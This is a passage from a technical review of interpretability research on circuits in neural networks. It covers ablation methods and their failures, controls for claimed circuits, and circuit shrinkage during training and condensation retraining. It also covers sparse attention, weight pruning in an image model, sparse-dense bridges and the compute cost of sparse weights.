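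The results also don't carry over directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori's models have two layers, while most of the OpenAI models have eight, and Drori's tasks use English instead of Python. The most important difference is the ablation method. All the failures come from circuits that Drori found with zero ablation, while OpenAI used mean ablation, and it is unknown how often the failures would occur with that method.

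Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural combinations of activations usually harm performance. This is a good argument about a typical set of deleted nodes, but a search doesn't return a typical set. In the 100-neuron network, deleting 80 neurons at random usually leaves enough interference to cause errors, but a search can still find the one set in half a million that never causes any.

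The necessity test is a better defense of the OpenAI circuits. If the interference cancels within 20 of the 100 neurons, it also cancels within the other 80, because the total over all 100 is zero. The network can therefore read x₀ perfectly without the chosen 20, so they would fail a necessity test. The OpenAI circuits passed, so they are not accidental sets of this kind.

A circuit can pass both tests and still misdescribe the model, because a node may be necessary in the intact model for one reason and useful in the circuit for another. Some nodes may also be necessary only because they keep later activations in their usual range. Drori encountered this problem when checking whether circuits contained the 20 nodes whose individual ablation did the most harm. All the circuits scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes had activations with no clear meaning and seemed to act like a constant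 offset. Drori therefore didn't count the low scores as strong evidence against the circuits.

Correct predictions about the intact model are stronger support for a circuit. The bracket circuit predicted two kinds of mistake, and the unpruned model made both. Zhang ran a similar test on a dense image model. After finding its circuits, Zhang removed 70% of the model's weights without retraining it, which cut accuracy on images of the American alligator from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights between nodes in the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Over 100 classes, restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% or 81% of the damage, depending on how Zhang had chosen the weights to remove. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The intact model therefore depends on something that the circuits mark, but the circuits are far from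 compact, with about 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes.

Circuits found by attribution may be less prone to these errors, because the method ranks nodes without directly optimizing the circuit's final loss. Drori expects this to be true of attribution graphs, the per-prompt circuits that the Anthropic team traced with cross-layer transcoders, but notes that someone should check. Transcoders can introduce a different error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy network that computes a known logical function in several steps. The transcoder could replace these steps with a sum of one-step circuits, which reproduced the outputs but left out the intermediate steps.

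### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

A comment on Drori's post, by someone who works on parameter decomposition, proposes the remedy for accidental cancellation mentioned earlier, which is to ablate only some of the nodes outside the circuit. One can choose them at random or with an adversary:

1. The analyst chooses the nodes to keep.
2. The adversary decides which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave on, using gradient ascent to make the loss as high as possible.
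3. The circuit passes only if its loss stays low anyway.

In the 100-neuron network, suppose the analyst has found 20 neurons without interference. With the other 80 turned off, every reading is correct. If a random ten of the 80 stay on, they add some interference, and about 1% of readings are wrong. An adversary can cause more errors by picking another variable and leaving on the 40 of the 80 neurons whose sign for that variable matches their sign for x₀. The signal is then 60, but the other variable adds or subtracts 40 and the remaining variables add noise, so about 8% of readings are wrong. If the network instead stored x₀ in 20 dedicated neurons and read it only from those, the other neurons could not affect the reading, whichever of them were left on.

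An adversary that could choose a different set of nodes for every input could exploit random noise to break even a correct circuit, so the commenter makes it choose one set for a whole batch. According to the commenter, this test also removes the need to freeze normalization, presumably because the circuit can no longer depend on the residual stream being unusually small. Bushnaq and colleagues train their decomposition of model weights against a similar adversary.

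The commenter suspected that accidental cancellation also affects recent circuits made of neurons, but had not checked. It is less likely in the 200-neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement, because Arora and colleagues chose them by attribution and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. An adversarial test of these circuits would still be useful, because it would show whether the other 458,000 neurons can interfere when only some of them are off.

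### Controls for a claimed circuit

A low loss and a small number of nodes are not enough to show that a model uses a circuit. The failures above suggest several further checks:

- Run the same search, with the same amount of tuning, on nonsense tasks that use the same inputs and the same number of possible answers. The real circuit should be much smaller than the nonsense ones.
- Run the search on a copy of the network with random weights, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT. If the random copy scores nearly as well as the trained model, the search itself could account for most of the result.
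- Test the circuit on kinds of input that the search never used, including some where two plausible rules give different answers. New sentences of the old kind would not have exposed the circuits that failed on same-gender pairs.
- Repeat the search with several random seeds, preferably with separately tuned settings, and report how all the accepted circuits behave. Zhang found that even two identical runs disagreed on about 3% of the nodes, because the hardware doesn't perform calculations in exactly the same way each time.
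- Compare each node's activations in the circuit with its activations in the intact model on the same inputs. If the proposed explanation calls a node a question detector, it should detect questions in both.

A random mask on the trained network is a common but weaker control. Zhang's random circuits agreed with the model on at most 67.9% of images, compared with about 90% for learned circuits of the same size. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains a model while removing edges, a random mask of the same final size did not match the chosen circuit in any of 32 cases. These results show that not every set of nodes or edges of that size would work. They don't show whether a search could have produced a circuit that the model does not use, because nobody fitted the random masks to the task.

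These controls also bear on the 16-fold gap in circuit size between dense and sparse models. Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to optimize it, and then comparing the two kinds of model again. Circuits would probably grow in both, as they did when Drori froze normalization. The gap would narrow if the sparse models' circuits grew by a larger factor than the dense models' circuits, and widen if they grew by a smaller one.

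## Training a model so that its circuits become smaller

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing different models or different searches. Researchers can also change a single model, keep its behavior nearly the same, and measure its circuits before and after. If the circuits shrink, their original size depended on how training had arranged the weights as well as on the task.

### Agreement circuits during ordinary training

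Circuits sometimes become smaller without any intervention. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and of ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410m, each started from a different random seed. The inputs came in pairs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1b reached 99.0% accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000 and finished at 94.8%.

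At each stage, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject noun with RelP and counted how many it took to pass two tests. Mean-ablating the neurons had to remove at least half of the preference for the right verb. Replacing their values with those from the sentence with the other subject had to shift the preference at least halfway toward that sentence's verb. For Pythia-1b, the count was 555 at step 2,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end. In eight of the ten smaller models, it fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58. Most of the decrease happened in about the first half of training, and in a few models the count later rose.

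The remaining two models had sudden jumps in loss late in training. One of them could still make verbs agree, but none of the 12 neurons that had mattered at step 50,000 were among the 30 that mattered at the end. The attention heads that mattered changed too. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the end of the sentence early in training, but a head in layer 13 later did most of this.

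Yao and colleagues then built a circuit by hand for the final Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and the layer 13 head. Ablating it removed 78% of the preference for the right verb, and swapping in its values from the other sentence produced 83% of the full shift. On sentences from Wikipedia, the figures were 73% and 82%. The rest of the model kept running during these tests, so the results don't show that the circuit could do the task on its own. The circuit also leaves out the first MLP, where ablation does general damage, and a weaker route through another head.

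Attribution may rank neurons poorly early in training, which would make early circuits look larger than they are and could explain part of the shrinkage. When the researchers checked this with a variant of their scoring method, the 16 top-ranked neurons still accounted for only 11% to 16% of the neurons' measured effect at step 2,000, compared with 55% to 66% at the end of training. They don't know what causes the shrinkage, and it isn't universal. Longer training generally enlarged the circuits of the sparse Python models, and in OLMo-2-1B the circuits for different IOI sentences had less in common as training continued.

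### Cutting edges and retraining

In *Circuit Condensation*, Sai Adith Senthil Kumar trains models to have smaller circuits. The experiments use four tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun between the subject and verb, continuing a repeated pattern of words (induction), and completing argument names in Python documentation. The eight models range from GPT-2 small to Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with four billion parameters. The nodes are whole attention heads and whole MLPs, which gives between 2,041 and 43,993 edges.

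The model's own weights stay fixed, and only an adapter trains. An adapter is a small correction to the weight matrices, which here has far fewer adjustable numbers than the matrices themselves. Each round has four steps:

1. Attribution ranks the remaining edges, and the procedure cuts the lowest 30%. A cut edge carries the activation from a similar prompt with a different right answer.
2. The adapter trains for up to 500 steps to make the cut model's output probabilities match the original model's.
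3. The procedure tests the result on new prompts. Accuracy has to stay within five percentage points of the baseline, both with the edges cut and with all of them restored. Perplexity on other text, which is the exponential of the average loss, may rise by at most 5%.
4. If the result passes, the next round starts from the smaller graph. If it fails, the procedure restores the previous edges and adapter and tries a smaller cut.

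The adapter learns from the original model's probabilities because training on the right answers could teach the model the task from scratch, using whatever edges remain.

The resulting circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. They were smaller than the best circuits from the unmodified model in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of 8.1 on average (geometric mean). The average factor was about 18 for IOI and induction, 5.1 for agreement and 2.7 for the Python task. In the other two combinations, the circuits were clearly larger. For agreement in GPT-2, for example, the method kept 453 edges, compared with 240 for an ordinary search.

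Several controls separate the effect of retraining from that of a better search:

| Procedure | Average size relative to the condensed circuit | Cases in which the condensed circuit was smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution on the unmodified model | 8.1 times | 30 of 32 |
| The same loop without weight updates | 7.4 times | 29 of 32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, then attribution | 4.7 times | 28 of 32 |

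The loop without weight updates barely improves on plain attribution, so the reduction comes almost entirely from changing the model. But training the adapter without cutting any edges left the number of edges that shared the attribution about the same.

The cuts also have to be gradual if the final circuit is very small. For circuits of at most 16 edges, the full procedure kept a median accuracy of 96.5%. Reaching the same size in five cuts gave 45.0%, and reaching it in one cut gave 2.6%, even though these versions could train longer after each cut. Above 200 edges, five cuts worked about as well as the full procedure.

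After the procedure had run on IOI, an ordinary circuit search on the adapted model found IOI circuits 16 times smaller than before, but the circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size. If the procedure had simplified the model in general, those circuits would have shrunk too.

### Circuits small enough to check exhaustively

A circuit with 13 edges has 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets, few enough to test every one. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the 19 condensed circuits that had 13 edges or fewer. In 11 of them, no smaller subset could do the task. Seven of the other eight contained one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when 3 were enough. The smallest comparable circuit from an unmodified model had 68 edges and therefore about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

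These checks avoid the hardness results for circuit search, but only within a circuit that the search has already found. A smaller circuit could exist among the thousands of edges outside it.

Removing a condensed IOI circuit from the adapted model cut accuracy from 99% to 52%, roughly chance, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. The condensed IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains 24 attention heads, 17 of which are among the 26 heads in the original IOI study. An equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model has 61 heads, including 25 of those 26. Condensation therefore discards many heads with no known role, but also some with a known role, including three of the eight backup name movers.

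Each MLP is a single node here, so a circuit with three edges can still include thousands of neurons. The edge count also leaves out any changes the adapter makes inside the remaining heads and MLPs. Some of the computation that used to require many edges may have moved into those components.

### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained whole models without choosing a task. They gave every link between two token positions in an attention head a gate that is either open or closed. With query qᵢ at position i and key kⱼ at position j,

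probability that the gate is open = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, whereas softmax alone always leaves a small positive weight. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to the cross-entropy loss staying below a target. When the loss rises above the target, the procedure automatically shifts emphasis from closing gates to prediction.

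GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its links open and OLMo-7B with 0.44%. The loss targets were slightly above the original models' losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. On one prompt that required copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed only 9 heads to preserve 90% of its preference for the right answer, while the original needed 61. On the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals.

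The drop in heads is better evidence of smaller circuits than the drop in links, because the retrained models have as many heads as before but far fewer links. GPT-2 as a whole kept only one link in 450, and OLMo one in 230, so a circuit with 97 times fewer links probably takes up a larger share of its model's links than before. Draye and colleagues also built most of these circuits for one sentence at a time and reported results from either zero or mean ablation, whichever gave the smaller circuit, though ranking the components over a whole task gave similar results.

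Some of GPT-2's old organization survived the retraining. For IOI and a number-comparison task, 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. Within a head, only 5% to 10% of the links that stayed open were among the strongest in the dense version, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. The retraining therefore did more than remove links from the original model.

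### Sparser weights without smaller circuits

Removing weights does not always make a model's circuits smaller. Zhang pruned the image model DeiT-III, retrained it to recover accuracy, and compared its circuits for 100 kinds of image with the dense model's. The main pruning method, Wanda, removes weights that are small or that multiply small inputs. For each kind of image, Zhang trimmed the two models' circuits until they reproduced their own models' decisions equally well.

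| Weights removed | Modularity of the weights | Circuit size, share of nodes | Circuit size, share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The modularity score measures how cleanly the connections divide into separate groups, compared with the same weights in shuffled positions. It almost quadrupled, but the circuits grew slightly. Retraining alone enlarged them by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. The growth depends somewhat on how deleted nodes are replaced. When Zhang used their activations on other images instead of their means, one of the 90% pruned models no longer differed clearly from the dense one in circuit size. None of the settings Zhang tried made the pruned circuits reliably smaller.

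The pruned circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense ones. As with the 16-fold gap in edges between dense and weight-sparse language models, we can infer little about nodes from this count, and here the missing weights were gone from the whole model.

Suppose a dense model carries one signal in 100 similar neurons, each with 1,000 input weights. Pruning 90% of the weights leaves 100 neurons with 100 inputs each, so the circuit keeps all of its nodes and a tenth of its edges. A single neuron with 1,000 inputs could carry the signal with a tenth as many weights as the pruned version, but pruning does not reward merging the neurons. Sparse training does, because it limits the number of nonzero weights during training, and merging the neurons frees 9,000 weights that can improve the model's predictions elsewhere.

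Wanda also removes the same share of input weights from every neuron, so it can't eliminate a neuron by cutting off its inputs. Pruning by weight size alone enlarged the circuits even more, by 2.12 points, so this is not the whole explanation. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. Training the same image model with sparse weights from the start would test this, but nobody has reported doing so. The Python models also differ in other ways, including their much higher sparsity of about 99.9%.

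Draye et al. and Senthil Kumar both obtained smaller circuits from dense models, so starting from a dense model is probably not the obstacle in itself. Both procedures closed links or cut edges while the weights were still changing, so the model could move its computation onto the remaining connections.

### Which model the small circuit describes

When retraining makes a circuit compact, that circuit exists in the retrained model but may not exist in the original. The two models can give identical probabilities on every text and still work differently inside, for example if one has 100 copies of a neuron where the other has a single neuron. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that matching the original's outputs does not constrain what happens inside, and the Pythia results show that the way a model does a task internally can change while its behavior stays about the same.

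*Circuit Condensation* offers several kinds of evidence that the old and new mechanisms are related. In the median case, a circuit from the unmodified model contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, but only 8% of an equally large random set. However, the procedure began by ranking the original model's edges with the same attribution method and kept the ones that scored well, which explains part of the overlap. The overlap also does not show what the edges carry once the adapter has changed the components at either end.

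The condensed circuits also chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts, and their outputs predicted its mistakes. Given one prompt the original got wrong and one it got right, the condensed circuits ranked the first as more likely to be an error 89.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for circuits of the same size from the unmodified model and 50% for guessing. This is useful for forecasting failures, but the adapter was trained to imitate the original's probabilities, including its mistakes, and a small model with a completely different mechanism could learn to do the same.

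In an IOI sentence, the S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid. The most informative test swaps this signal between two sentences, which should change the answer according to the published account. The swap changed the answer in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a comparable circuit from the unmodified model, and 64.5% in the whole unmodified model. The condensed circuit thus keeps a mechanism that researchers had already found in GPT-2, which an arbitrary new solution would be unlikely to do. But it follows the published account more closely than GPT-2 itself does, plausibly because condensation removed other routes, such as the backup heads, that help the original model keep its answer.

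Better evidence would come from using the small circuit to predict unexpected behavior in the original model. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit this way to find a mistake on long lists that dense models also made. They could similarly look for unusual IOI sentences that mislead the condensed circuit and test them on the unmodified GPT-2.

How much the objection matters depends on what the circuit is for. Draye and colleagues say they don't aim to preserve the dense model's circuits, because they regard those circuits as too spread out to interpret. If a company replaced the original model with the retrained one, a circuit from the retrained model would describe the system the company ran. The company would have to accept somewhat worse predictions, since condensation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by a median of 9%. Someone who needs to explain a model already in use can't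 replace it with a retrained one.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense model without changing it. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with bridges before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values.

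Besides predicting the next token, the sparse model and the bridges must make each model's activations predictable from the other's. A run that starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other must also give nearly the same probabilities as the dense model alone. A four-layer model has eight blocks, each of which could run in either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, but training covers only the runs that switch models once.

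This is a stronger requirement than matching final outputs, because the two models also have to match at every stage in between. It still doesn't determine what happens inside a block, where a sparse MLP could turn the same input into the same output by a different method.

The researchers tested the bridges by changing one node in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. They took the difference between the node's activations on two kinds of prompt and multiplied it by that node's row of the bridge, which gave a direction that can involve every coordinate of the dense model's residual stream. Adding this direction at full strength corresponds to switching the node from one value to the other.

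In one test, the node tracked the type of quotation mark. The dense model read a string that opened with a double mark, and the researchers pushed the node toward its value for a single mark. The probability that the model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, the node was strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as lines beginning with `while`. Pushing it toward its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

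These results fit the idea that a dense model can have a simple variable that is hard to see in its own coordinates. In each of the two tests, a single node in the sparse model corresponded to a direction in the dense model, and moving along that direction changed the dense model's output as expected. But the bridges had been trained to produce output the dense model could use, and the researchers picked both nodes by hand. Each test also changed only one variable, and neither test shows that the dense model computes that variable, or uses it afterwards, through the same steps as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues call the work a preliminary exploration.

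### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as comparable dense models, which limits how far this approach can go. This is mainly because the fastest circuits in a modern GPU multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, these circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are irregular, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero ones. The chip can either process the whole block, zeros included, or handle only the nonzero weights on its slower circuits.

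Training takes further compute and memory, because the procedure still computes gradients for the zero weights and the optimizer keeps running averages for every weight. Discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues think efficiency could improve, since many neurons in their models never become active and specialized software could skip some of the zeros. But they think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight separately takes extra space on any chip.

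They therefore consider it infeasible to train a sparse counterpart for a frontier model and explain all of its behavior. One of their proposals is to build a series of sparse models up to roughly the ability of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in larger dense models. Making only the attention sparse takes much less compute. Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 this way in seven days and OLMo-7B in 14, each on a single GPU. But their method leaves the MLP weights dense, so it can't produce circuits as detailed as those in the Python models, where a reader can follow every connection of a neuron.
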